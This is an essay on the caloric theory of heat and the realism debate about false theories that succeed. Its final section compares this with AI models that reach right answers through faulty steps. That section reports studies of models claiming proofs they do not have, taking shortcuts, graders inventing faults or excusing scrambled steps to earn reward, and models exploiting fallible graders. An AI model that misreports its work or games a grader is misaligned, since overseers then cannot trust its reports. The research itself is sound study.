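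Substituting the rival theory of heat into Carnot's theory would have been more informative. The equation for small temperature differences stays the same, but the two-engine proof fails. A physicist in 1824 could have learned that the limit on engine efficiency was in doubt if heat could turn into work. Carnot got about that far in his private notes. The test could not have shown that the limit was true, because proving it without caloric required a principle that nobody proposed until 1850.

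A premise that is nearly true in a narrow range should fail outside it, so one can also extend its results beyond that range. Carnot did this with his law for specific heats. By his figures, the specific heat of air becomes negative at about 4,000 atmospheres, and above that pressure air would get colder when heated.

The absurd result did not refute the conservation of heat, because Carnot could reasonably have blamed the gas laws instead. He warned in a footnote that his theorems might not be exact outside the range where experiments had confirmed the gas laws, and no one had confirmed those laws at 4,000 atmospheres.

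Testing the caloric formula for the work of an engine would have shown even less in 1824. The formula set the limit on that work about a sixth too high, but engines of the day fell so far below the true limit that no one could have detected the error from their performance. The formula also gives impossible values at much higher temperatures, but these would not have looked impossible before Joule measured how much work a given amount of heat is equivalent to.

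The remaining test is to check what else the premise implies. Rumford had reported that water shrinks as it warms from 32 to about 41°F, which is strange if heating a body means filling it with a fluid that pushes its particles apart. He also found that heating a body does not make it measurably heavier. Truesdell explains that neither fact refuted the theory, because a calorist could suppose that caloric acts differently on water than on other substances and weighs almost nothing. Whewell thought that if a hypothesis were true, such adjustments should bring it new support. He complained that calorists had to alter theirs to include latent heat, but that the laws of latent heat gave it none.

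The specific heat of air should have been a better check, because calorists could not adjust their theory so easily there. But Delaroche and Bérard's faulty experiment seemed to show the variation the theory required, and Mendoza calls this result "clear endorsement" of parts of the theory. A careful physicist who made this check in 1824 would have become more confident in a false premise.

With accurate data, the same check would have been strong evidence against the caloric theory, because the theory combined with constant specific heats gives Newton's value for the speed of sound even if sound is adiabatic. Truesdell concludes that either sound is not adiabatic or the caloric theory is wrong.

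This case differs from the unrelated case above only in the probability of E when A and C are both true, which is 0.1 instead of 0.9. The overall probability of E falls to 0.3. The finding that sound is a fifth faster than Newton thought now lowers the probability that the fluid exists from 0.5 to 0.17, but still raises the probability that sound is adiabatic, to 0.83.

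## Whether caloric deserves credit for the successes

Scientific realists hold that successful theories are true, or close to the truth, even about things nobody can observe. Their main argument is that the success of science would otherwise be a miracle, as Hilary Putnam put it (quoted in Stanford 2003, *Pyrrhic Victories for Scientific Realism*). Caloric is an awkward case for them because physicists seem to have derived the speed of sound and the limit on the efficiency of heat engines from a theory about a fluid that does not exist.

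In *A Confutation of Convergent Realism* (1981), the philosopher Larry Laudan listed caloric among theories that succeeded in their day but that scientists later rejected, usually because their central object, such as phlogiston or the ether, does not exist. Laudan concluded that success is a poor guide to truth. Philosophers call this argument the pessimistic induction, because it suggests that scientists will eventually reject today's successful theories too.

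Stanford also gives a version of the argument that does not rely on a prediction. If the success of thermodynamics shows that it is true, then heat is not a conserved fluid, and the caloric theory was successful but false. Success therefore does not show that a theory is true, and the realist loses the reason for believing thermodynamics.

### Two quick replies

Some realists argue that "caloric" referred to something real. Clyde Hardin and Alexander Rosenberg suggested in 1982 that an old term can refer to whatever plays the causal role its users had in mind. By that rule "caloric" referred to the energy of moving molecules, or to entropy if Callendar was right, and Myrvold has shown how much the choice of word can obscure. Stanford answers that this does not help realism, because anyone who trusted the calorists' claims about caloric would still have believed that it was a fluid and that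 its quantity never changed. Realists want us to trust current theories' descriptions of their objects, not just to agree that the terms refer to something.

Stanford objects in the same way to calling the caloric theory "approximately true". Philip Kitcher, another realist, had compared himself to an author who is confident of each main thesis in a book but admits in the preface that there must be a mistake somewhere. Stanford thought the caloric theory was more like a book whose main thesis is wrong.

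Other realists try to remove caloric from the list. Kinzel notes in *Narrative and Evidence* that they usually restrict their claim to mature sciences and to theories that made successful predictions. LSE's *Chang's Challenge from Caloric*, a page of questions for philosophy students, asks whether Laplace's correction counts as a novel prediction. It does not in the plainest sense, since experimenters had measured the speed of sound long before 1816. But caloric stays on the list because the Thomson brothers' prediction about ice under pressure was certainly novel.

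### Accepting only the parts that produced the success

The most influential reply grants that the caloric theory was both successful and false, and asks which parts of it produced the success. Stathis Psillos made this reply in a paper of 1994 and again in his book *Scientific Realism* (1999). It goes roughly like this:

1. A theory's success supports only those of its claims that helped to produce the success.
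2. The caloric theory's main successes were the laws of calorimetry, the laws of adiabatic change and Carnot's theory of engines.
3. None of these depended on heat being a material substance.
4. All of them are approximately true, and one can deduce them from thermodynamics.
5. The leading calorists were themselves cautious about the fluid, so this division is not something that realists invented afterwards.

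The second, third and fourth steps follow Psillos's summary of the 1994 paper, which PhilArchive reproduces. The general view is called selective realism. In *A Critique of Localized Realism*, Elsamahi (2005) calls it "localized" realism because it confines belief to certain parts of a theory. He criticises both the view and the history of caloric that Psillos offered to support it.

Selective realism fits the probability example in the previous section, where the speed of sound supported the claim that sound is adiabatic but not the existence of a caloric fluid. It is harder to tell whether Psillos has correctly separated the parts of the caloric theory that deserve credit for its successes from the parts that don't.

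For calorimetry and adiabatic change he has, as the earlier sections showed.

Carnot's theory is a harder case. Psillos is right that it does not depend on heat being a substance, but the two-engine proof requires that heat be conserved, which is also false. Psillos does not mention this requirement in his third step, so he credits true claims with a result that Carnot derived partly from a false one.

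His fourth step has a similar gap. "Carnot's theory" includes the claim that the work from a unit of heat depends only on the two temperatures, which thermodynamics implies. But it also includes Carnot's rule for adding up the work of a chain of engines. Thermodynamics contradicts that rule, which is accurate only over small ranges of temperature.

### What Black and Lavoisier believed

Psillos's fifth step matters because a realist who uses modern science to decide which parts of an old theory produced its successes will always pick the parts now considered true. If the calorists themselves had already set the fluid aside, the realist can identify those parts without relying on modern science.

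Psillos relies mainly on Joseph Black and on Lavoisier and Laplace's 1783 memoir. As Psillos reads him, Black thought the fluid theory more probable than its rival but suspended judgement, because it left some experiments unexplained and needed special assumptions. Votsis and Schurz quote Black's admission that the failure of heated bodies to gain weight was a "strong objection" to the theory. They also quote the passage in which Lavoisier and Laplace decline to choose between heat as a fluid and heat as motion. Lavoisier and Laplace noted that friction favours the motion hypothesis, while the fluid hypothesis explains other phenomena more simply. They adopted only what the two hypotheses shared, namely that the quantity of free heat stays the same when bodies are simply mixed.

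Stanford disputed both readings in a 2006 book. He argued that Black distrusted all theorising, as followers of Newton in eighteenth-century Scotland commonly did, so his caution is weak evidence that he doubted caloric in particular. Black rejected the motion theory because it could not account for latent heat, and he called William Cleghorn's version of the fluid theory the most probable he knew. In the memoir, Lavoisier and Laplace were presenting a new instrument and wanted readers from both camps to use it. Later in it, they explained particular phenomena by treating heat as a substance.

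Two years after the memoir, Lavoisier wrote that one can "hardly think about these phenomena" without admitting a special fluid. In his 1789 textbook, he again found it difficult to conceive of them any other way. Both passages, which Stanford quotes in *Pyrrhic Victories*, describe the substance as "whatever it is", which shows some caution about the nature of caloric but no doubt that it exists.

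Scholars also disagree about whether history can settle such a quarrel. Kinzel, in *Pluralism in Historiography*, argues that the standards nearly everyone accepts for judging historical accounts are often too weak to decide between rivals, while stronger standards tend to favour one side's philosophy. Cañas (2025), in *Metahistorical reasoning and philosophical disagreement*, takes the caloric debate as a counterexample. Both sides agree that one must read past scientists in their own context and use all the relevant texts, and Cañas thinks these standards are enough to decide the case in Stanford's favour.

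That seems right for Lavoisier. It is less clear for Black, because someone can consistently call a hypothesis the best available without believing it, since the most probable of several hypotheses can still be more likely false than true.

A scientist's confidence in a premise is a poor guide to whether the derivation depends on it. Laplace relied on particles of caloric to derive his formula for the speed of sound, but the formula does not depend on them. Carnot's proof does depend on the caloric theory, even though he had doubts about it.

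### What led to a result and what it needs

In *Preservative Realism and Its Discontents*, Hasok Chang (2002) objects to Psillos's third step. He argues that beliefs about the properties of material caloric, which later physicists rejected, were central to the theory's successes.

The warming of compressed air is the clearest example of a success whose explanation depended on the caloric fluid. According to the LSE page's summary of Chang's argument, calorists defined temperature as the density of sensible caloric, so they reasoned that squeezing latent caloric out of a gas raised its temperature. Laplace applied this reasoning to sound waves.

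The caloric theory correctly predicts how much air warms when it is compressed. Suppose a mole of air at 300 kelvin is compressed by one per cent of its volume. It would absorb about 25 joules if it expanded by that much at constant temperature, so a calorist expects the compression to release 25 joules of latent caloric. That would warm the air by 1.2 degrees, which is the correct amount. The 25 joules actually come from the work done by whatever pushes the piston. The two figures agree because the heat an ideal gas absorbs in an isothermal expansion equals the work it does.

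The two explanations predict different results when air expands into an empty vessel and pushes against nothing. A calorist should expect the air to cool as much as air that drives a piston, because the same increase in volume makes the same amount of caloric latent. James Joule found in 1845 that its temperature hardly changes.

So Chang is right that the fluid was central to the calorists' explanation, and Psillos is right that the formula does not depend on it. They disagree partly because "the success depended on caloric" can mean either that the result does not follow without caloric, or that nobody would have found it, or found it as soon, without thinking in terms of caloric. Columbus sailed west partly because he thought the earth was much smaller than it is. That mistake helped bring him to America, but reaching America was not evidence that the earth was that small.

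The table separates the two for the main results.

| Result | Does it need the fluid? | Does it need conservation of heat? | How caloric helped someone find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat lost equals heat gained in a mixture | No | Only where no work is done, and there it is true | It made the rule seem obvious |
| Laplace's formula for sound | No | No | It suggested that the heat absorbed in expansion comes out again in compression |
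| Carnot's limit | No | Yes, in his own proof | It suggested that heat works by falling from hot to cold |
| Carnot's equation for small temperature differences | No | No, once one accepts that the limit is the same for all substances | It suggested the cycle that the equation describes |
| Lower freezing point of ice under pressure | No | No, on the same condition | It suggested that moving heat between bodies at one temperature costs no work |

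Caloric gave Laplace real but limited help. Experimenters already knew that compression warms air, so nobody needed caloric to predict it. Laplace linked Biot's account to the two specific heats, and the picture of a gas that takes up caloric and gives it back makes that link easy to see. Someone who thought of heat as motion could have found the link by measurement and algebra, but nobody did.

Carnot probably owed caloric more, since the conservation of heat led him to include a cold body from the start.

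The caloric theory deserves a good deal of credit for helping people find these results. But that gives no reason to believe that caloric exists, and the realist's argument is about reasons for belief. Realists who use the miracle argument ask how a false theory could lead to true results so often. Part of the answer is that a false theory can suggest a true relation between measurable quantities, which people can then check without relying on the theory.

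Chang adds that a claim can be false even if later scientists keep it. In 1783, for example, Lavoisier and Laplace could point to the conservation of heat as common ground between the two rival theories, at least for simple mixtures, and physicists kept it, in a much more general form, until about 1850. A realist in 1840 who trusted whatever had survived every earlier dispute about heat would have trusted this false claim.

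### Sorting the premises without hindsight

Stanford's main objection would stand even if Psillos were right about every derivation. A selective realist today must decide which parts of current theories to believe before anyone knows which parts will survive, and so must use a method that scientists could have applied to caloric at the time. Stanford takes Lavoisier's remarks to suggest that scientists sort badly. Lavoisier thought that only a subtle fluid could produce the phenomena of heat, but molecular motion produces them. Stanford finds similar misjudgements in James Clerk Maxwell on the ether and August Weismann on heredity. In a new pessimistic induction, Stanford argues that because scientists have repeatedly misidentified the parts of their theories that success required, we should not trust our judgement about which parts of our theories it requires.

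The history of caloric contains better evidence for this than the remarks Stanford quotes. Carnot and William Thomson both thought the theory of heat could hardly do without the conservation of heat, but in 1851 Thomson gave up that assumption and kept most of the results.

But Lavoisier was saying what he could imagine as a cause of melting, boiling and expansion, not what a particular calculation needed. When he and Laplace considered a calculation, the heat balance of a mixture, they correctly said that it did not depend on what heat is. Poisson likewise saw that the formula for the speed of sound did not need Laplace's particles. Scientists seem to have been much better at judging what a calculation required than what a physical process required.

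Scientists of the time did not reliably recognize which results depended on caloric. Poisson, for example, kept the superfluous heat function. Thomson and Clausius did not work out which of Carnot's results survived until each had decided that heat can turn into work. The change of theory gave them a motive to check, but the algebra they used had been available since Clapeyron's paper of 1834, so someone could have checked earlier.

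The best selective-realist answer to Stanford starts by identifying the premises used to calculate each observation the theory got right. It counts only those premises as tested. This can be done without knowing which parts of the theory later science kept.

It also deals with Carnot's proof, which looked like the worst case for selective realism because a false premise was essential to it. Carnot's limit was a theorem, and before 1850 nobody had confirmed it by measuring an engine, since real engines fell far short of it. People had confirmed, at least roughly, that Carnot's function μ has the same value for different substances, that different gases absorb equal heat in equal expansions, and that pressure lowers the freezing point of ice by the predicted amount. These results all follow from the equation for small temperature differences. That equation needs Carnot's general assumption,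 that the work depends only on the heat absorbed and the two temperatures, but it does not need heat to be conserved. Carnot used conservation to justify the general assumption. A selective realist in 1850 could therefore have believed the assumption because of the measurements, without deciding whether Carnot's argument for it was sound.

This answer works, but applying it takes a good deal of restraint. In 1849 Thomson knew of only one proof of Carnot's limit, and it used the conservation of heat. If he thought the limit would probably be false without conservation, the experiment on ice gave him a reason to believe in conservation too, just as the linked case in the previous section gave a physicist a reason to believe in the fluid. To avoid the mistake, he would have had to suspect that another proof was possible when nobody had found one. People can use the rule in advance, but a form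 of Stanford's worry remains, because they can apply it correctly and still overrate a premise when they cannot think of a substitute.

### What carried over to the modern theory

Votsis and Schurz defend a different way of dividing the theory. They are structural realists, who hold that science can discover how unobservable things are related to one another and to what we observe, but not what those things are in themselves. John Worrall revived this view in 1989 to accommodate both the miracle argument and the pessimistic induction. If structural realism is correct, the relations that made the caloric theory successful should reappear in the kinetic theory, even though the fluid does not.

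Votsis and Schurz list five successes of the caloric theory and examine two. Thermal expansion is their clearer case, since in both the caloric and modern theories more heat produces more outward push, which increases volume. The theories match less closely on melting and boiling. Both include Black's observation that ice does not get warmer as it melts. But Votsis and Schurz concede that a shared observation is not enough, because an anti-realist such as Bas van Fraassen, who thinks that theories can give us the truth only about what is observable, also expects observations to survive. Beyond this observation, both theories claim that some unobservable cause keeps the temperature constant. Calorists thought the cause was latent caloric, whereas in the modern theory the added energy goes into breaking the bonds between molecules.

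These similarities are very general. Almost any theory of latent heat would say that something hidden accounts for it. The reasoning about expansion is more definite, but it has exceptions, since water just above its freezing point shrinks when heated.

A more serious difficulty is that if structure means relations between quantities, then it includes the conservation of heat and the function that Laplace and Carnot used for the total heat in a gas. Both are false, and neither is a claim about what heat is made of. Votsis and Schurz observe that the caloric and kinetic theories both have a conserved quantity, which is caloric in one and the total energy of a closed system in the other. That similarity hides the mistake that Thomson and Clausius had to correct. Stanford complains that nobody has a clear way to separate a theory's structure from its content. Even a clear way would not have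 been enough for caloric, because the theory's structure and content each include both true and false claims.

Votsis and Schurz could fairly reply that they claim only that the structure that produced a success survives. But they would then have to go through the derivations to identify that structure, as any other selective realist must.

According to Votsis and Schurz, Chang also argues that whatever survived from the caloric theory into the kinetic theory concerns only observable phenomena, and so gives realists no advantage over van Fraassen. They reply that he does not discuss their two cases, and that realism is also compatible with the survival of observable regularities. But Chang's description is accurate for the results of Laplace and Carnot, which relate quantities that an experimenter can measure without a view on what heat is. Laplace's formula relates the speed of sound to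 pressure, density and two specific heats, and Carnot's general assumption relates work to heat and temperature.

Selective realists can therefore explain why the caloric theory's success was no miracle without claiming that the fluid was nearly real. But van Fraassen would also accept the parts of the theory they keep. The caloric case does not refute selective realism, but it also gives no reason to extend belief from measurable quantities to the hidden things that are supposed to explain them.

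## Correct answers and faulty steps in AI reasoning

People judge AI systems largely by their answers, as realists judged the caloric theory by its successes. The systems discussed here are large language models, programs that learn to produce text by training on huge amounts of it. Reasoning models are language models trained to write out their working at length before they answer.

A right answer can come with bad working in three ways. A step may be invalid, as when someone crosses out both sixes in 16/64 and gets the correct answer, 1/4. The steps may be valid but start from a false premise. Or the written working may not have produced the answer, for instance if a model already has the answer from its training text and writes steps that lead to it.

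Caloric is mainly a case of valid steps from a false premise, as in Carnot's two-engine proof. The distinction between a false premise and an invalid step isn't sharp, because an invalid step can be made valid by adding a false premise. For example, cancelling the 6s in 16/64 gives the correct answer, 1/4, by an invalid step, but the step becomes valid if the false rule "matching digits cancel" is stated as a premise.

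The parallel is weakest when the written working did not produce the answer. Nobody seriously doubts that Carnot went through the argument in his book, but it is less certain that a language model followed the steps it wrote. *ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) split 1,260 AI solutions into small steps and mapped which earlier steps each one built on, according to the text. For one model's mathematics, the study compared this map with how much the probabilities of the words in a later step changed when an earlier step was hidden from the model. These measurements predicted the written links hardly better than assuming that each step depends on the few before it. Some of the mismatch may be noise, but the text is clearly not a reliable record of which steps influenced which.

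### Rewarding answers and rewarding steps

The simplest way to train a model to reason is to have it attempt each problem many times, check its final answers against an answer key, and adjust it to make the kind of working that led to correct answers more likely. This method also rewards faulty working that happens to reach the correct answer, such as reducing 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out the sixes. The alternative is to grade every step.

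Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, compared two ways of training a model to solve school arithmetic problems. One version of the model learned only from whether its final answers were right, and another learned to imitate worked solutions written by people. They were about equally accurate, with the first getting 23.5 per cent of the answers wrong and the second 22.3 per cent. But when people checked the solutions that had reached the right answer, they found mistakes in 19.8 per cent of the first model's and 11.4 per cent of the second's.

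The researchers also trained separate models to score solutions and pick the best of 96. Even with this selection, the model trained on answers alone made mistakes in 12.4 per cent of its solutions with right answers, compared with 3.8 per cent for a model trained and selected by step grades. These percentages are rough. The 12.4 per cent would fall to 2.1 if only mistakes found by both human raters counted, and rise to 22.8 if mistakes found by either counted.

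One of their results favours answer grading: a scoring model that had learned only from final answers agreed better with the human step marks than with the answer marks it was trained to predict. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a similar idea. It rewards a checking model only for predicting whether a solution's answer is right, on the grounds that a checker that spots bad steps will predict better. This works when bad steps lead to wrong answers, but when a false premise leads to a right answer, as in Carnot's proof, the reward trains the checker to accept the premise.

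Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, tested step grading on harder problems and at a much larger scale. People labelled about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions, stopping at the first mistake in each. A model trained on these labels then chose the best of many solutions to each new problem, and the chosen solution had the right final answer on 78.2 per cent of 500 competition problems. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, the model scored 72.9 per cent, against 63.8 for a scoring model trained on final answers and 61.3 for taking the most common answer.

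The two scoring models had been trained on different sets of solutions, so the researchers repeated the comparison with smaller models and identical data, and step grading again did better. However, they judged every chosen solution by its final answer. The experiment therefore shows that step grading finds more correct answers, but it doesn't show how often the reasoning behind them was sound.

### How often the working fails

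Sheng, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models*, assessed both the models' answers and their reasoning. Olympiad medallists wrote 200 new problems about inequalities, each with a short answer that a program could check. A typical problem is to find the largest constant $C$ for which $a + b \ge C\sqrt{ab}$ holds for all positive $a$ and $b$ (the answer is 2). One AI judge checked the answer, and four others checked the working for general claims based on a few examples, gaps in the logic, unjustified rounding and wrong arithmetic.

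The last column of the table is calculated from the other two.

| Model | Right answer (%) | Right answer and sound steps (%) | Share of right answers with sound steps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 mini | 71.5 | 6.0 | 8 |
| o1 | 62.5 | 8.0 | 13 |
| o3 | 37.0 | 21.0 | 57 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.0 | 6.0 | 86 |
| Average of all models | 43.0 | 5.0 | 12 |

Ranking these models by their answers nearly reverses their ranking by how trustworthy the reasoning behind their correct answers was. Gemini 2.5 Pro probably scored so low because it reached the length limit on its reasoning, but when it did reach an answer, its steps were usually sound.

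The judges made mistakes too. On solutions that people had labelled, the arithmetic judge was right only 71 per cent of the time, while the others were right 91 to 96 per cent of the time. But arithmetic errors were rare. The most common fault by far was a gap in the logic, which the judges found in 85 per cent of solutions on average. A model can leave a gap by asserting something true without proving it, so much of the unsoundness is a lack of proof rather than a false step.

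*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) cites a study by Mahdavi and colleagues, who checked solutions to 455 olympiad problems by hand. When o1 got the final answer right, its whole solution was correct only 12.5 per cent of the time, close to the 13 per cent in the table.

These were the models of 2024 and early 2025, and progress since then has been very fast on problems that ask for a proof, where there is no short answer to get right by luck. In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) had experts grade eleven models on the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. The best model scored 12.6 points out of 42, or 30 per cent, and seven scored 2 points or less, though the models almost always claimed to have solved the problem. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 scored 98.2 per cent on the 2026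 olympiad.

Petrov and colleagues also found a case of good reasoning followed by a wrong final answer. A model called QwQ correctly worked out that every even number satisfied the conditions of one problem. But its training had rewarded a single final answer in a box, and it put only the number 2 in the box.

A model that can write sound proofs does not always do so, and sometimes claims a proof where none exists. *Beyond Benchmarks* describes a test in which researchers altered theorems from recent papers to make them false, then asked models to prove them. Any proof had to contain an error. GPT-5.5 avoided claiming a proof 71.7 per cent of the time, GPT-5.4 37.7 per cent and Claude Opus 4.6 4.5 per cent.

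Shortcuts also remain common where only the answer counts. For *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026), experts with doctorates examined 300 solutions by GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro without knowing how an automatic checker had rated them. They put the rate of shortcuts at 45.9 per cent in mathematics and 26.5 per cent in physics. A shortcut need not involve a false statement, so these rates aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones. But they suggest that a model's skill at writing proofs on request is a poor guide to how it reaches an answer when nobody asks for a proof.

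Researchers disagree about whether the gap between right answers and right reasoning grows or shrinks as models get larger. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs* quotes an earlier finding that the gap grew with model size, but in its own tests the gap shrank for the largest and best models. The olympiad results fit the newer finding better.

### Who grades the steps

Human step labels are expensive, so researchers increasingly use AI graders, which can score faulty solutions too highly. Petrov and colleagues had three models grade olympiad solutions, giving them the marking scheme and a correct solution to each problem. o3-mini awarded its own solutions 19.5 points, while human experts awarded them 0.9. By 2026 the best grader was far more accurate. GPT-5.4 gave Claude Opus 4.6's olympiad proofs 47.0 per cent, exactly the human score, though Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the same proofs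 66.1 per cent.

A right answer makes a grader more lenient. *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026) gives two examples in which someone had scrambled the steps of a correct solution. In one, the AI grader solved the problem itself, got the same answer and passed the solution without checking the steps. In the other, it noticed that the steps were out of order but made up a reason to give full marks.

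Graders also repair arguments without saying so. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) describes a grader that was given a faulty proof, supplied its own argument and reported no error. Callendar did much the same for Carnot when he read "caloric" as entropy and declared that the original proof needed no correction. It helped to tell the grader to repair the proof openly, then mark the original wrong if the repair was more than trivial.

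Even a grader can give a proof the right score for the wrong reasons. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a model to list the faults in a proof and give it a score of 0, 0.5 or 1, and rewarded it for matching experts' scores. The model could earn full reward on a bad proof by inventing faults, as long as its score was right. So they trained a second model to check whether the faults were real, and made the reward depend on that check as well. The average quality of the fault lists, as rated by the second model, rose from 0.85 to 0.96. They then used the grader to train a proof-writing model, which scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90.

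The method of combining step grades matters as much as who gives them. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) scores each step from 0 to 1 and calls a solution flawed if the average is below 0.8. A ten-step argument with nine perfect steps and one false step scored 0 would average 0.9 and pass. Carnot's proof could pass in the same way. Lightman and colleagues instead multiplied the probabilities that each step was correct, so a single bad step was enough to give a solution a low score.

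*VeriGate* (2026) warns that models trained against a fallible grader can learn to exploit its mistakes, which raises their grades without improving their reasoning. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) therefore prefers fixed rules, which a program can check, over a learned judgement of each step. In mathematics, the strictest such check is a formal proof checker.

### What a proof checker certifies

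Lean is a programming language for writing definitions, theorems and proofs so precisely that a small program can check every step. If a proof passes, the theorem follows from the axioms of mathematics and any assumptions the theorem states. The result of the check doesn't depend on how confidently the argument is worded or whether a person or an AI wrote the proof.

Lean can't check whether the formal theorem means what its author intended. In one test in *Beyond Benchmarks*, a model translated 41 recent research results into Lean, and a human expert then checked each translation. Another program ensured that nobody could use tricks of Lean's syntax to change a statement's meaning. As of May 2026, the best models had proved seven of the 41. That score shows how hard such proofs were for models at the time, but it doesn't measure how reliable a proof is once it passes Lean's check.

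Nor can Lean tell whether a physical assumption is true. One could formalize Carnot's argument by describing each engine with three numbers: the heat it takes in, the heat it gives out and the work it does. The theorem would assume that:

- every engine gives out as much heat as it takes in
- a reversible engine can run backwards
- no combination of engines can do work and leave both the hot body and the cold body unchanged.

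Lean would accept a short proof, from the assumptions of caloric theory, that no engine gets more work from the same heat than a reversible engine does. If reversible engines are assumed to be available between any two temperatures, Lean would also accept a proof of Carnot's rule for adding up the work of a chain of engines, which is false. Both proofs would be valid, because Lean checks only whether the conclusion follows from the assumptions.

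Contradictory assumptions are worse. Suppose someone formalizes Laplace's theory in Lean and assumes that heat is a state function, that air obeys the ideal gas law, that its specific heats are constant, and that their ratio, γ, is 1.4. The first three assumptions imply that γ is 1, which contradicts the fourth. In standard logic anything follows from a contradiction, so Lean would accept a proof of any value for the speed of sound.

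Formal proof would still have helped the calorists. Carnot left the assumption that heat is a state function to a footnote, but in Lean it would have to appear in the theorem, where every reader could see it. Anyone could then delete an assumption and rerun the checker to see whether the proof still passed.

### An astronaut on the scales

A language model might write a short derivation like the following when asked what bathroom scales would read under an astronaut in a space station orbiting 400 kilometres up with its engines off.

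1. Scales register how hard a person presses on them.
2. There is no gravity 400 kilometres above the earth.
3. Without gravity or engines, nothing presses the astronaut onto the scales.
4. The scales read zero.

The answer is right and the steps are valid, but the second line is false, because gravity at that height is about 89 per cent as strong as on the ground. The solution would get full marks against an answer key, and it would pass a proof checker if the second line were entered as an assumption. A step grader could catch the error only by using some physics.

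The four tests from the section on false premises show how much the answer depends on that line. Without it, the other lines no longer lead to zero, so the derivation needs the premise. If one replaces it with the true figure of 89 per cent, the answer is zero only if one adds that the station, the scales and the astronaut are all falling around the earth together, so that nothing presses on the scales. The derivation is more like Carnot's proof than Laplace's formula, because a true premise has to replace the false one.

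Extending the argument exposes the error. If the scales were in a rocket hovering 400 kilometres above one spot on the ground, the second line would still imply that gravity contributes nothing to the reading, but a 70-kilogram astronaut would see about 62 kilograms. The last test, checking what else the premise implies, exposes the error without a new experiment. If there were no gravity at that height, the station would fly off in a straight line instead of circling the earth.

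These tests work better here than they would have for a physicist in 1824, because anyone can look up the strength of gravity. On a research question, the person checking the AI may, like the calorists, have no measurement that distinguishes the false premise from a true one.

### When a false step matters

There is still a good case for judging an AI by its answers. Suppose that faulty reasoning gives the right answer to one hard question in ten. Its chance of getting twenty unrelated questions right is then one in $10^{20}$. Examiners also set the questions in advance and count the failures, whereas textbooks kept the successes of the caloric theory and dropped most of the rest. A long run of right answers on hard, varied problems is therefore much better evidence of good reasoning than Laplace's and Carnot's two successes were for the caloric theory.

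The questions have to include cases where the faulty step would give a wrong answer, though. A thousand tests of Carnot's rule on engines working across a single degree would all have come out right to within 1 per cent, but the rule would still have failed at large temperature differences. Similarly, in the astronaut example, a thousand questions about orbiting spacecraft with their engines off would not expose the faulty step.

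Many false steps are also harmless. Lee and colleagues used an AI judge to find errors in the working of reasoning models, then traced how each error affected the final answer. Of the erroneous steps, 79.6 per cent had no connection to the final answer, often because the model had abandoned that approach. Another 6.0 per cent contributed to a right answer, and only 14.4 per cent led to a wrong one. Models often fix their own mistakes. Where a model explicitly corrected an earlier step, 84 per cent of the corrected versions were right, compared with 64 per cent of the originals. A grader that rejects a solution at its first mistake will therefore reject a lot of good work.

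*RFEval* (2026) uses the term "silent correction" for reasoning that ignores an earlier mistake and continues with different logic. The answer may be correct, but the false statement remains in the written reasoning, where someone could copy it.

A false step becomes dangerous when it is reused, which can happen during training. In one method that Uesato and colleagues tested, the model learns from its own solutions, filtered only by whether the final answer was right. The model could then imitate any false premise that passes the filter when it solves other problems. Because of this concern, the researchers discarded the samples from early rounds, which contained many mistakes, for the models they had not first trained on human solutions.

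A faulty step can also be reused when an AI system keeps notes during a long task, or when a person applies its explanation to another problem. The answer that an astronaut's scales read zero does no harm by itself. But if the notes contain the line "no gravity at 400 kilometres", and the next task is to calculate the thrust a rocket needs to hover at that height, the answer will again be zero. This time it will be wrong, and a rocket given no thrust will fall.
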